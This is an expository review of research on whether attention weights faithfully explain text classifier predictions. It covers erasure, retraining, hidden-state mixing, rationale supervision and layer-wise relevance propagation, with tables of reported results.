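Serrano and Smith held attention to a lower standard. They treated a heatmap as a ranking of the vectors that enter the attention layer and left open how well those vectors represent the original words. Their test sets one or more attention weights to zero, rescales the others to sum to one again, and runs the last layer on the resulting document vector. The rescaling keeps that vector at a normal size, so the last layer does not receive inputs unlike those in training.

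In "Is Attention Interpretable?" (2019), Serrano and Smith tested several kinds of network on four datasets with five or ten classes. The main networks have the two-level recurrent design of Yang and colleagues, so their final attention layer assigns weights to sentences. For each text, Serrano and Smith erased either the largest weight or another chosen at random and checked whether the predicted class changed.

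| Dataset | Neither erasure changed the class | Only erasing the largest weight did |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo (question topics) | 89.6% | 8.7% |
| IMDB | 84.2% | 12.2% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 87.1% | 7.6% |
| Yelp | 87.7% | 8.9% |

Erasing the largest weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random one. When the random weight had the bigger effect, the two weights tended to be nearly equal. But even when the largest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, the effects of erasing them were often small and almost equal. The sentence with the largest weight was also seldom necessary for the decision, even though most of these texts had ten sentences or fewer.

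Because a text can repeat the same evidence, Serrano and Smith also erased weights from the top of a ranking down until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should require few erasures. They compared four rankings: random, by attention weight, by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each weight, and by the product of weight and gradient.

Attention often did better than random, but in many cases it was clearly worse than the gradient. The tests included 16 models with an encoder, a layer that adds context to the word vectors. In ten of these, the gradient needed fewer erasures than attention for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient did better than attention at least 1.6 times as often as it did worse. The product of weight and gradient often needed slightly fewer erasures than the gradient alone, as one would expect from a measure of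 each position's contribution to the class score.

The test slightly favors the gradient, which is calculated for the predicted class, because it measures how soon the model stops predicting that class as positions are erased. Erasing a position with strong evidence for another class makes the prediction more secure. Attention does worse here partly because its weights don't show which class a position supports, or whether it counts for or against that class. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that a broader definition of importance would count a push toward any class, and they say that testing it would be difficult. But the narrower definition, which counts only support for the predicted class, is the relevant one for someone who wants to know why a comment was labeled "toxic".

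They also do not claim that the gradient finds the smallest possible set. Trying every combination of positions would take far too long, so they could only compare the rankings with each other. The comparison shows that attention often misses a smaller set, but not how small the smallest set is.

The results depended on the encoder. In models with a recurrent encoder and attention directly over words, the prediction often stayed the same until a large share of the weights was removed. It changed much sooner when a convolutional layer gave each word only its closest neighbors as context, and sooner still with no encoder at all. In the models without an encoder, attention ranked importance about as well as the gradient did, or better, which matches the high correlations for the averaging encoder. This is probably because a recurrent encoder spreads the evidence over many hidden states. Leaving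 out the encoder lowers accuracy somewhat, from 49.1% to 45.4% for the word-level model on the ten-class IMDB data.

### Masking words and retraining

Changing weights in a trained model always carries the risk that the model behaves oddly in a situation it never met in training. Madsen and colleagues avoid this by training again after each change. Their test works on words and has these steps:

1. Train a classifier and rank the words of every text with the explanation method.
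2. Replace the top 10% of the words with a mask symbol.
3. Train a new classifier on the masked texts and rank the remaining words again.
4. Repeat, and compare the loss of accuracy with that from masking random words.

If a method finds the important words, masking them should lower accuracy faster than masking random words. Ranking the words again in step 3 accounts for repeated evidence. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a classifier may rely on "great" alone, so a faithful explanation would not mark "liked" as important. Once "great" is masked, the new classifier has to rely on "liked", which the next round can then mask. Without the new ranking, the test would wrongly count against the explanation. On the diabetes records, gradients passed only when the words were ranked again.

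Madsen and colleagues compared attention with three gradient-based measures, using the same LSTM design as Jain and Wallace and eight of their datasets. No measure was consistently better than the others, and faithfulness depended on both the dataset and the model. Integrated gradients, one of the three, needed about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient and was rarely worth it. Attention gave the sparsest explanations. Madsen and colleagues count this as an advantage when measures are equally faithful, because people find short explanations easier to understand.

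This conclusion is more favorable than Jain and Wallace's on much the same material, partly because the tests address different questions. Retraining shows whether the highlighted words contain information that any classifier of this kind would need. It is less direct evidence about one particular classifier, because every round after the first uses a newly trained model. Removing a word that the original model ignored can still lower accuracy if later models would have needed it. Erasing weights tests the original model itself, but under conditions it was not trained for.

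### Tests and reviews from 2025 and 2026

The dispute is unresolved. Lopardo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that neither side had given its claims a solid theoretical foundation. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022), a survey whose current version includes papers up to 2025, still presents the question as a debate and describes methods for evaluating explanations as immature.

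Recent work puts more emphasis on intervention, or changing part of a model and observing the effect. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that looking at attention weights alone is not enough to establish what a model uses. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the earlier tests mostly concerned classifiers, and it extends the approach to language models by moving 16% to 24% of their attention.

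One new test outside text favored attention. *CVTA* (2026) introduces a model that predicts measurements taken at irregular times. Following Serrano and Smith, the paper sets either the three largest or the three smallest attention weights to zero, rescales the rest and measures the change in prediction error. Removing the smallest weights had almost no effect, and the paper takes the results as evidence that the weights are faithful. The result for the smallest weights is weak evidence, because if they were already close to zero, removing them would barely change the weighted sum in any model, faithful or not. Comparing attention with another ranking, such as one by gradients, would have been a harder test.

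*When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) compared attention weights with the effects of interventions in a system that detects fake speech. The two agreed fairly well for one type of attack, with a correlation of 0.62 (p = 0.03). For another type, the same attention mechanism gave a correlation of −0.28 (p = 0.35), which is no evidence of agreement. The attention maps were numerically stable in both cases, so stability was no guide to which of them to trust. The first correlation and its p-value imply only about a dozen data points, so the exact numbers are unreliable. Still, the pattern resembles the one in the LSTM experiments, where the diabetes records gave opposite results for the two classes of a single model. The paper recommends treating a heatmap as an explanation only after an intervention has confirmed that the model depends on the highlighted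 parts.

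## How hidden states mix words, and how training can tie the weights to words

An attention weight applies to a hidden state, which in a bidirectional LSTM can carry information from the whole text. A high weight on a comma's hidden state may therefore reflect the meaning of the words around the comma. If many hidden states carry the same information, shifting weight among them also has little effect on the classifier's output.

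### Swapping two weights

Suppose a review consists of the word "awful" and a full stop, with an attention weight of 0.9 on "awful" and 0.1 on the full stop. The table compares two invented classifiers. In one, the LSTM has spread the meaning of "awful" to both hidden states. In the other, each hidden state describes only its own position. The table shows the evidence for "negative", with b_c set to zero.

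| Hidden states | Evidence at "awful" | Evidence at the full stop | Score | Score with the weights swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Separate | 3 | 0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

Swapping two weights changes the score by the difference between the weights times the difference between the evidence values. With mixed hidden states, the evidence values are equal, so the probability of "negative" stays at 95%. With separate hidden states, the probability falls from 94% to 57%.

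Both classifiers have the same heatmap, but only the one with separate hidden states needs the larger weight to be on "awful". The other still depends on "awful", since deleting it would change both hidden states. If most of that classifier's weight were on the full stop, the heatmap would show the weights correctly but mislead readers about which word the prediction depends on.

Mixing probably explains why shuffling an LSTM's weights often changed so little in the experiments of Jain and Wallace.

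### How similar the hidden states are

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured how similar the hidden states within a text are by averaging the cosine between each hidden state and the mean of them all. A cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. On eight text classification datasets, the hidden states of an ordinary LSTM had an average similarity of 0.46 to 0.77. Vectors with random directions would have scored between 0.02 and 0.25, depending on the dataset.

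Mohankumar and colleagues used an LSTM that ran in one direction only, so a hidden state could carry information about its own word and earlier ones. The hidden state at a sentence's final full stop could therefore contain information from the whole sentence, and the attention layer seems to have used it. Punctuation marks made up 11.0% of the tokens in Yelp reviews but received 28.6% of the attention. In Amazon reviews they made up 10.5% and received 34.0%. The researchers suggest that the hidden states at punctuation marks summarize the context instead of describing the punctuation.

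Similarity is an indirect measure of whether the weights matter, because the class score depends on the evidence, not on the whole vector. The hidden states (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) point almost the same way, with a similarity of 0.98. If the class vector is (0, 10), their evidence values are 2 and −2, and swapping unequal weights would change the score a lot. The diabetes records may be a real example. Their hidden states had a similarity of 0.61, higher than on Yelp, yet in Jain and Wallace's experiments, shuffling the weights greatly affected positive predictions.

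### Keeping the hidden states apart

Mohankumar and colleagues tried two ways of making hidden states less alike. Their Orthogonal LSTM computes each new hidden state, then subtracts the part that points in the same direction as the average of the earlier ones. Their Diversity LSTM keeps the usual equations but adds the similarity measure to the training objective as a penalty.

The table gives the similarity for the ordinary and Diversity LSTMs, followed by the percentage accuracy of all the models. The last column shows the accuracy of a network with attention that processes each word without its context.

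| Dataset | Similarity, ordinary | Similarity, Diversity | Ordinary LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Orthogonal LSTM | No context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.68 | 0.20 | 81.8 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 80.1 |
| IMDB | 0.69 | 0.08 | 89.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| Yelp | 0.53 | 0.06 | 95.6 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 92.9 |
| Amazon | 0.50 | 0.05 | 93.7 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 87.9 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.77 | 0.15 | 93.6 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 87.7 |
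| Diabetes | 0.61 | 0.08 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 87.1 | 85.4 |
| Anemia | 0.46 | 0.09 | 88.5 | 90.1 | 90.2 | 88.3 |

The Diversity LSTM in most cases lost little accuracy, but on SST it did no better than the network without context. It may have become easier to explain there partly because it lost the benefit of context that the LSTM had provided. On Yelp and Amazon, it kept most of that benefit.

Several tests suggest that the new weights are more faithful. Shuffling them changed the output much more, and erasing hidden states in order of weight changed the predicted class sooner. The correlation between the weights and gradients rose from 0.55 to 0.79 on Yelp and from 0.43 to 0.77 on Amazon. (These are Pearson correlations, which depend less than Kendall's τ on the order of the many unimportant words.)

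Shuffling and erasure test hidden states, and the Diversity LSTM does not require a hidden state to describe its own word. The states could all differ while the full stop's state still carried the meaning of "awful". Mohankumar and colleagues therefore also tested words. For each classifier, they trained a separate network to select a short set of words from which the classifier could still predict accurately, then measured the share of attention those words received. On IMDB, the share rose from 47% with the ordinary LSTM to 76% with the Diversity LSTM, although the selections became shorter. On Amazon, it rose only from 35% to 40% while the selections grew from 16% to 24% of the words, so the weights had not become more focused on what the classifier needed.

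The heatmaps also became more plausible. Attention to punctuation fell to 3.1% on Yelp and 13.8% on Amazon. Annotators compared the heatmaps of the ordinary and Diversity LSTMs for 200 Yelp reviews, and the majority preferred the Diversity LSTM's for 72% of them. This preference isn't evidence that the heatmaps are faithful, because people would prefer shaded adjectives to shaded full stops whichever tokens the classifier relied on.

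### Tying each hidden state to its word

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, blame the training objective. A classifier only has to get the class right, so its hidden states can discard whatever does not help with that, including which word was at which position. They trained bidirectional LSTMs with extra incentives to keep this information, and compared four designs:

- Appending the word vector to the hidden state.
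- Adding the word vector to the hidden state, known as a residual connection.
- Penalizing the squared distance between the hidden state and the word vector.
- Hiding 15% of the words during training and making the network predict each one from the hidden state at its position.

The distance penalty is a compromise, because forcing the distance to zero would make each hidden state equal its word vector, and the LSTM would contribute nothing. A setting chosen for each dataset controls the penalty's strength.

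The table shows F1 scores with additive attention, averaged over five training runs. The number in brackets is the change when the trained weights are shuffled.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Word vector appended | Distance penalty | Hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 (−5.0) | 83.7 (−4.7) | 83.5 (−18.0) | 82.8 (−15.6) |
| AG News | 95.9 (−3.9) | 95.9 (−2.6) | 95.0 (−14.6) | 95.2 (−6.6) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 (−14.1) | 91.3 (−28.2) | 91.4 (−43.2) | 91.5 (−66.0) |
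| IMDB | 88.3 (−13.4) | 88.3 (−14.0) | 87.1 (−43.3) | 87.5 (−26.5) |
| Anemia | 92.4 (−22.4) | 92.8 (−22.2) | 91.3 (−27.6) | 89.7 (−37.7) |

The distance penalty and the hidden words made predictions depend much more on where the weights were, while lowering scores by at most 2.7 points. Some of the losses from shuffling the weights look larger than they are. An F1 of 25.5 on 20 Newsgroups is worse than random guessing would achieve if both classes were about equally common. Perhaps most positions lean slightly toward one class, so shuffling causes nearly every text to be assigned to that class.

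Appending the word vector usually changed little, presumably because the last layer can ignore the extra numbers. Adding it through a residual connection had similar effects, although it kept more information about the word than most of the other designs. Tutek and Šnajder estimated this with mutual information, which measures how much the hidden state reveals about the word vector. For the most frequent words in SST, mutual information rose from 2.3 in the ordinary LSTM to 5.1 with the residual connection and 4.9 with the distance penalty. A hidden state can evidently preserve its own word and still carry information about the rest of the text, so training has to limit that other information to tie a weight to a word.

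A more direct way to detect mixing starts from the class score. Because the weights sum to one, the score of a two-class model is also

z = Σ_i α_i (w·h_i + b)

The bracketed part, turned into a probability, is what the classifier would predict if position i had all the weight. In an example sentence from SST, most positions in the ordinary LSTM, including those of neutral words, gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence. With the distance penalty, the probabilities for neutral words stayed close to 50%.

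The probability, averaged over all positions in AG News texts, fell from 0.89 in the ordinary model to 0.62 with the distance penalty. Almost any position in the ordinary model was therefore enough to classify a news text, which fits the small losses from shuffling on that dataset. On IMDB, the ordinary model's average was only 0.63, and shuffling caused larger losses.

Extra LSTM layers mix words further. In a preliminary experiment on IMDB, shuffling lowered the ordinary classifier's score by 13.4 points with one layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. With the distance penalty, the drop was still 41.1 points with two layers but only 21.3 with three.

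Tutek and Šnajder count this greater sensitivity as a gain in faithfulness, which is reasonable for the hidden states. However, they define weights as faithful if they fall on words that a human reader considers relevant, which is somewhat confusing because that is closer to plausibility. They acknowledge that their methods are not foolproof and that most of their datasets have no human markings to test against.

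Another approach gives the attention itself context-independent information about each word. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that three such mechanisms made explanations more faithful without reducing predictive performance.

### Training attention on the words people mark

Developers can also train the attention layer to match target weights. In *HateXplain*, annotators marked the words that justified calling a post hateful or offensive, about 5.5 words in an average post. Two or three people marked each post, and their markings became the target weights.

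For example, three people might all mark "fool" in "you are a fool", and one of them might also mark "you". The average markings are 0.33 for "you", 1 for "fool" and 0 for the other words. A plain softmax would give "fool" a target weight of only 0.44 and each unmarked word 0.16. Dividing the averages by a small number before the softmax puts more of the weight on the words marked most often. Dividing by 0.2 gives "fool" 0.95. For normal posts, all words get the same target weight, so the heatmap should be evenly pale, with no arbitrary word shaded. Training then penalizes differences between the attention weights and the targets.

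Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, did something similar with BERT, training just one of its many sets of attention weights on the marked words, and only for hateful and offensive posts. The table combines their results with those of *HateXplain*. Word agreement is the F1 score of the highlighted words against the marked ones. Comprehensiveness again measures the effect of removing the highlighted words. Sufficiency is the fall in the predicted class's probability when only those words remain, so lower is better.

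| Measure | LSTM | LSTM, marked words | BERT | BERT, marked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification F1 | 0.614 | 0.629 | 0.674 | 0.682 |
| Word agreement | 0.369 | 0.506 | 0.497 | 0.651 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.278 | 0.281 | 0.447 | 0.417 |
| Sufficiency | 0.001 | 0.039 | 0.057 | −0.013 |

Plausibility improved clearly in both models and classification improved slightly, but faithfulness did not improve. In the LSTM, comprehensiveness was flat and sufficiency got worse. Comprehensiveness for words chosen by LIME rose from 0.308 to 0.343, so attention fell further behind LIME on the same classifier. Increasing the penalty in *HateXplain* improved agreement with the marked words but lowered comprehensiveness.

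Mixing is a likely explanation. The penalty moves the weights to the marked positions, but the LSTM can learn to carry evidence from the rest of the text into the hidden states at those positions. The heatmap then matches the human markings even though the prediction still depends on other words.

BERT has even more freedom because most of its attention weights are not supervised in this way. Eilertsen and colleagues describe their explanations as more faithful, but only the sufficiency score supports this, not the comprehensiveness score. In another experiment, they varied the penalty from zero to 100. A stricter measure of overlap with the marked words rose from 0.019 to 0.572, while classification hardly changed. Supervision worked about equally well on any set of weights in the later layers they tried. One set can apparently learn to mark the words people expect without much effect on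 how the rest of BERT classifies the post.

Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), however, report in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* that training their model's attention on human markings made the explanations faithful. It also raised performance by 4 to 8 points. Without this training, the attention was often on the wrong words. They studied the sentiment that one person or group in a text expresses toward another. Such a text can express several sentiments about different people, so choosing the right words may matter more for the prediction than it does for a short hateful post.

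*Bi-Attention HateXplain* (Tchuente Mondjo, 2026) changed the attention layer of the LSTM classifier. People tend to mark whole phrases, but the weights of neighboring words often differed sharply. The new model computes the weights with another bidirectional recurrent layer, which makes them smoother. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.281 to 0.310 and sufficiency improved from 0.039 to −0.060, while word agreement fell slightly, from 0.506 to 0.487. Faithfulness and plausibility can therefore move in opposite directions, although these differences are small. The added layer also makes each weight depend on the neighboring words, so it doesn't help tie a weight to a single word.

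*Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) compares three ways to make attention more plausible: training the weights to match human markings, training them to match targets from a simple automatic rule, and penalizing them for spreading out. All three helped to some degree in recurrent classifiers. According to the paper, ordinary attention spreads its weights over too many words, the opposite of what Risch and colleagues saw.

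The markings depend on who makes them. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) report an agreement of 0.49 between annotators of HateXplain posts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In one post about immigration, two annotators marked mostly the groups under attack and chose "hate speech". A third also marked "idiot" and chose "offensive". Averaging such markings produces a target that mixes reasons for different classes. Muscato and colleagues trained BERT models on several versions of the markings, including ones that preserve disagreement. No model type they compared was best on every measure, and they caution that attention may not reflect a model's reasoning even after such training.

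### The weights still have no sign

The weights stay non-negative and the same for every class when hidden states are kept apart or tied to words, because the attention layer still applies a softmax before the model computes any class score. Training on marked words does not change this either, since the targets are never negative and each post has the same targets for "hateful", "offensive" and "normal".

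Eilertsen and colleagues' model correctly classifies a friendly post containing a reclaimed slur as non-offensive, with 99% of the supervised weight on the slur. They see this as a sign that the model takes context into account. But a moderator would see the same dark shading if the model had treated the slur as evidence of hate and other words had outweighed it.

Tutek and Šnajder's position probabilities point toward a class because they are computed with the class vector. In one review, the word "difficult" made all their classifiers predict "negative", which Tutek and Šnajder present as a failure to understand a simple nuance. Tying hidden states to words makes these probabilities more informative, because the probability at "difficult" then mostly reflects that word.

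### Do heatmaps help people?

Even a faithful heatmap may not help people judge when to trust a classifier. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested this with 180 people who had no background in machine learning. Participants saw a network's classifications of bird photographs, and every group but one also saw explanations, each from a different method. They then predicted which images the network would classify correctly. The study measured trust by how well participants recognized the network's successes and failures, and reliance by combining the two.

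None of the five methods that produced heatmaps led to significantly better trust or reliance than no explanation. Two other methods did. One scores how much a concept such as stripes mattered, and the other describes what change to the image would have led to a different answer. Participants rated the usefulness of the heatmaps between 1.5 and 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, and that of the three methods without heatmaps between 6.1 and 7.4.

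Annotators preferred the Diversity LSTM's heatmaps, but they only had to choose the better of two explanations, which is easier than predicting the classifier's mistakes. Their preference therefore doesn't show whether the heatmaps would improve anyone's judgment.

Despite its title, the study by Akula and Zhu provides little evidence about attention weights in text classifiers. The task used images, and none of the five heatmap methods displays attention weights. With about 20 people per group, the study could also have missed a moderate benefit. The methods included LIME and LRP, so if the result applies to text, it counts against their heatmaps as much as against heatmaps of attention weights.

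## How layer-wise relevance propagation scores words for a class

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gives words scores that, unlike attention weights, depend on the class and can be negative. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015) to divide an image classifier's score among pixels. Applying LRP to LSTMs requires an extra rule because their gates multiply numbers together.

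### Dividing a score among the inputs

Each number that a layer computes is the value of one unit. In a linear layer, the value of unit j is

z_j = Σ_i x_i w_ij + b_j

Here x_i is the value of unit i in the layer below, w_ij is a trained weight and b_j is a trained constant called the bias. Unit i therefore adds x_i w_ij to unit j. LRP uses these amounts in four steps:

1. Choose a class and give its output unit a relevance equal to the class score. All other output units get zero.
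2. Divide each unit's relevance among the units below it, in proportion to what they added to its value.
3. Add up the shares that each lower unit receives from the units above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 down to the word vectors, then add up the relevance of a vector's entries to get the word's score.

If unit j has relevance R_j, the share that goes to unit i is

R_j × x_i w_ij / (z_j + ε × sign(z_j))

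The sign is −1 if z_j is negative and 1 otherwise. The stabilizer ε is a small positive number, such as 0.001, that keeps the denominator away from zero. A function that acts on one unit at a time, such as tanh, passes the relevance through unchanged.

Suppose one unit in a review classifier combines information from the words "superb" and "dull". The input from "superb" has a value of 0.8 and a weight of 3, so it adds 2.4. The input from "dull" has a value of 0.5 and a weight of −2, so it subtracts 1.0. With a bias of 0.6, the unit's value is 2.0. The last layer multiplies this value by 1.5 for "positive" and by −1 for "negative", which gives class scores of 3.0 and −2.0. The table leaves out ε, which is too small to matter here.

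| Source | Added to the unit | Relevance for "positive" | Relevance for "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 2.4 | 3.6 | −2.4 |
| dull | −1.0 | −1.5 | 1.0 |
| Bias | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| Total | 2.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 |

"Dull" has a negative score for "positive" because it lowered the value of a unit that supports this class. The same unit counts against "negative", so every word's score for that class has the opposite sign. A real classifier has many units with different weights for each class, so the scores for two classes are rarely exact opposites. With five classes, a word can support several of them. Arras and colleagues therefore applied LRP to each class separately in their work on newsgroup topics.

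### How much of the score reaches the words

In the example, the two words' scores for "positive" add up to 2.1 instead of 3.0. The other 0.9 stays with the bias, which receives no input from any word. The stabilizer also absorbs some relevance. If ε were 1, the words would get 2.4 and −1.0, the bias would get 0.6, and the stabilizer would absorb the remaining 1.0. The words' scores are guaranteed to add up to the class score only if the network has no biases and ε is zero.

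In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) tried a version that spreads these losses evenly over the units below, so that the total stays the same from layer to layer. It did slightly worse in their word deletion tests, and they recommend the simpler version.

Scores can add up to the correct total without being meaningful. Bach and colleagues give the example of a rule that distributes relevance according to the size of each contribution and ignores its sign. In the review example, this rule would split the "positive" score of 3.0 into 2.1 for "superb" and 0.9 for "dull", so "dull" would appear to support "positive". Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy, so a word's score depends on which rule is used.

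### The rule for gates

Each gate in an LSTM multiplies another number, called the signal, such as the candidate in "input gate × candidate". The formula for linear layers cannot divide relevance between the gate and the signal, because neither adds a separate amount to the product. Arras and colleagues give all of the relevance to the signal.

For example, suppose one entry of the memory has these values:

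- The forget gate is 0.9 and the old memory is 1.0, so their product is 0.9.
- The input gate is 0.5 and the candidate is −0.6, so their product is −0.3.

The new memory is the sum, 0.6. If its relevance is 2.0, the linear rule gives 3.0 to the first product and −1.0 to the second. The gate rule then gives all of the 3.0 to the old memory, all of the −1.0 to the candidate, and zero to both gates.

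The gates still affect the relevance scores. If the input gate were 0.1, the candidate would add only −0.06 to the memory, and its relevance would shrink from −1.0 to −0.14. Arras and colleagues argue that a gate has already had its effect when the classifier makes its prediction, because it controls how much of the signal passes through.

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* adds a mathematical argument that approximates the product of gate and signal from the nearest point where it is zero. A gate is never exactly zero, so at that point the signal is zero and the gate has its actual value. Only the signal differs between that point and the actual values, so the signal gets all of the relevance. The approximation is not exact for a standard LSTM because tanh flattens for large inputs.

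The gate rule in effect treats the gates as fixed weights. *MambaLRP* (2024) applies a similar idea to Mamba, a newer sequence model whose parameters also change with the input. It treats those parameters as constants during the backward pass, which keeps the total relevance the same.

Because the candidate also depends on the previous hidden state, some of its relevance goes to earlier words. More reaches them through the old memory, where each step back multiplies a word's share by another forget gate. With forget gates of 0.9, 12% of the share is left after 20 steps. This is reasonable because the same gates reduced what the memory kept of those words.

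### Sentiment in five classes

Arras and colleagues tested the gate rule in 2017 on a bidirectional LSTM without an attention layer. The model sorted sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Its accuracy was 46.3% on the 2,210 test sentences, and 82.9% when the only classes were positive and negative.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) was compared with squared gradients, which measure sensitivity and are never negative. For the class "very positive", the words with the highest LRP scores included "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous", and those with the lowest included "wrong" and "forgettable". Squared gradients were highest for words such as "broken-down" and "lackadaisical", and lowest for words like "into" and "that". They evidently picked out words with strong meanings, whichever class those words supported. The LRP list was not perfect, since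 it also had "wall" and "screen" near the top.

To compare the methods numerically, Arras and colleagues removed up to five words from each of the 1,849 sentences with at least ten words. If the classifier had labeled a sentence correctly, they removed the words with the highest scores for the true class, which should lower accuracy. If it had been wrong, they removed the words with the lowest scores, which should raise accuracy. LRP had the largest effect in both cases. Removing the words with the lowest squared gradients helped less than removing random words, because it mostly removed words that didn't matter.

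Signed scores are especially useful for negation. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) built short phrases from words whose sentiment the same classifier recognized, and averaged the words' LRP scores for the predicted class.

| Type of phrase | Predicted class | Average scores | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" | negative | not 2.5, good −1.4 | 213 |
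| "very good" | very positive | very 1.1, good 4.5 | 347 |
| "not very good" | negative | not 2.7, very −0.3, good −2.0 | 1,745 |

In "not good", the negation supports the negative prediction and "good" counts against it.

LRP can also help find the cause of an error. The classifier got "it never fails to engage us" wrong, and the LRP scores suggest that it treated "fails" as strongly negative and ignored "never". The classifier did take "never" into account in the simpler sentence "never engages us". Arras and colleagues suspect that the strong sentiment of "fails" outweighed the negation.

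### A task with known answers

Because nobody knows the correct relevance of a word in a film review, Arras and colleagues also used two arithmetic tasks in the 2019 study for which they did know it. Each input was a sequence of random numbers, two of them set apart by a special position. The LSTM had to add these two numbers in one task and subtract the later one from the earlier one in the other. They trained 50 LSTMs for each task, each with a single memory cell, and all of them learned it almost perfectly.

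In subtraction, the relevance of the earlier number should rise with its value (a correlation of 1), and the relevance of the later number should fall as its value rises (a correlation of −1). The table shows these correlations, followed by the results of a deletion test on the film reviews. A method scores 0 on that test if it does no better than removing random words, and 100 if it does as well as ranking words by how much the probability of the true class falls when the word's vector is set to zero, which is close to what the test measures.

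| Method | Earlier number | Later number | Removing supporting words | Removing opposing words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, gate gets nothing | 0.99 | −0.99 | 97 | 49 |
| LRP, proportional shares | 0.03 | −0.08 | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, equal shares | 0.08 | −0.29 | −3 | 3 |
| Gradient × input | 0.98 | −0.99 | 66 | 31 |
| Occlusion | 0.99 | −0.69 | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | −0.26 | −0.50 | 92 | 36 |

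Occlusion here sets a word's vector to zero and measures the change in the class score instead of the probability. Contextual decomposition splits an LSTM's calculation into the part that comes from a chosen word and the rest. Both methods work almost perfectly for addition, where order does not matter, but not for subtraction. Arras and colleagues suggest that the network handles occluded inputs poorly because its training inputs always contained two relevant numbers.

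LRP with the gate rule is the only method that did well on both the subtraction test and the removal of supporting words. Gradient × input passed the subtraction test but was clearly worse on the film reviews. This also shows that the two methods differ for LSTMs. They give identical scores only in simpler networks without gates or tanh, when ε is zero.

Arras and colleagues describe the subtraction task as a minimum requirement. A method that correctly explains an LSTM with one memory cell may not correctly explain one with hundreds. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* reports that LRP's results on these tasks got worse with more cells, possibly because larger networks also store the numbers in their gates.

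### Mixed documents and distant subjects

Deleting words leaves broken sentences that may confuse a classifier. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) introduces two tests that keep every sentence whole.

The hybrid documents were made by shuffling the sentences of a test set and joining them in groups of ten. If a classifier assigns such a document to electronics, the word with the highest relevance should come from a post about electronics. The test sets were Yelp reviews with two classes and newsgroup posts with 20.

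The agreement test uses an LSTM that reads the beginning of a sentence and predicts whether the next verb will be singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above encourages", "link" should receive the highest relevance, although "editor" is closer to the verb.

The table shows how often the word with the highest relevance was a correct one for the LSTMs. The LIME variant samples passages of up to six words instead of deleting random words. The third row uses newsgroup posts in which a person had marked the relevant words.

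| Correct word | Random choice | Gradient × input | LIME variant | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a Yelp review of the predicted class | 70% | 81% | 93% | 91% |
| From a newsgroup post of the predicted class | 22% | 59% | 83% | 79% |
| Marked by a person | 6% | 14% | 76% | 74% |
| Subject of the verb | 27% | 73% | 67% | 86% |

The LIME variant was slightly better than LRP on the documents but much worse on verbs, because its short passages often can't contain both the subject and the end of the sentence. It was hardly better at finding the subject than always choosing the last word before the verb, which would be right 66% of the time. Poerner and colleagues recommend LRP for both kinds of task, along with DeepLIFT, a related method that got nearly the same results.

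These percentages are only rough measures of faithfulness. A positive review can contain a negative sentence, and a classifier can have good reasons to rely on a word other than the subject. In "few if any events in history are", for example, the word "few" is a good clue that the verb is plural. The comparison between methods is more reliable because they were all evaluated with the same imperfect test.

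The human markings can also omit words that a classifier relies on. The surname "Kolstad" appears 13 times in the newsgroup posts, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so a classifier could well learn to associate it with the topic. For a convolutional network, LRP marked the name as evidence for electronics, but the person marking the text did not. Counting this as a mistake would penalize an explanation for revealing that the classifier uses a surname as evidence.

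These studies are good evidence that LRP, with the right gate rule, finds words that affect an LSTM's predictions. None of them tested attention weights, so they cannot show by how much LRP would outperform attention on the same model.

### Should saliency methods replace attention?

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue that the debate about attention has overlooked an obvious alternative, saliency methods, which include LRP, gradients and occlusion. These methods are designed to show which input words mattered most for a prediction, which is also the goal of most papers in the debate. The user is usually a developer who wants to understand or improve the model and therefore needs a faithful explanation. Bastings and Filippova see no good argument for using attention for this goal and this user.

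Bastings and Filippova give two main reasons for preferring saliency methods to attention weights as explanations. First, saliency methods usually follow the whole calculation from the word vectors to the class score, while an attention weight describes a single step, after the LSTM has mixed information from different words. Second, researchers often test attention by comparing it with gradients. Bastings and Filippova ask why, if gradients are good enough to be the standard, researchers don't use them as the explanation.

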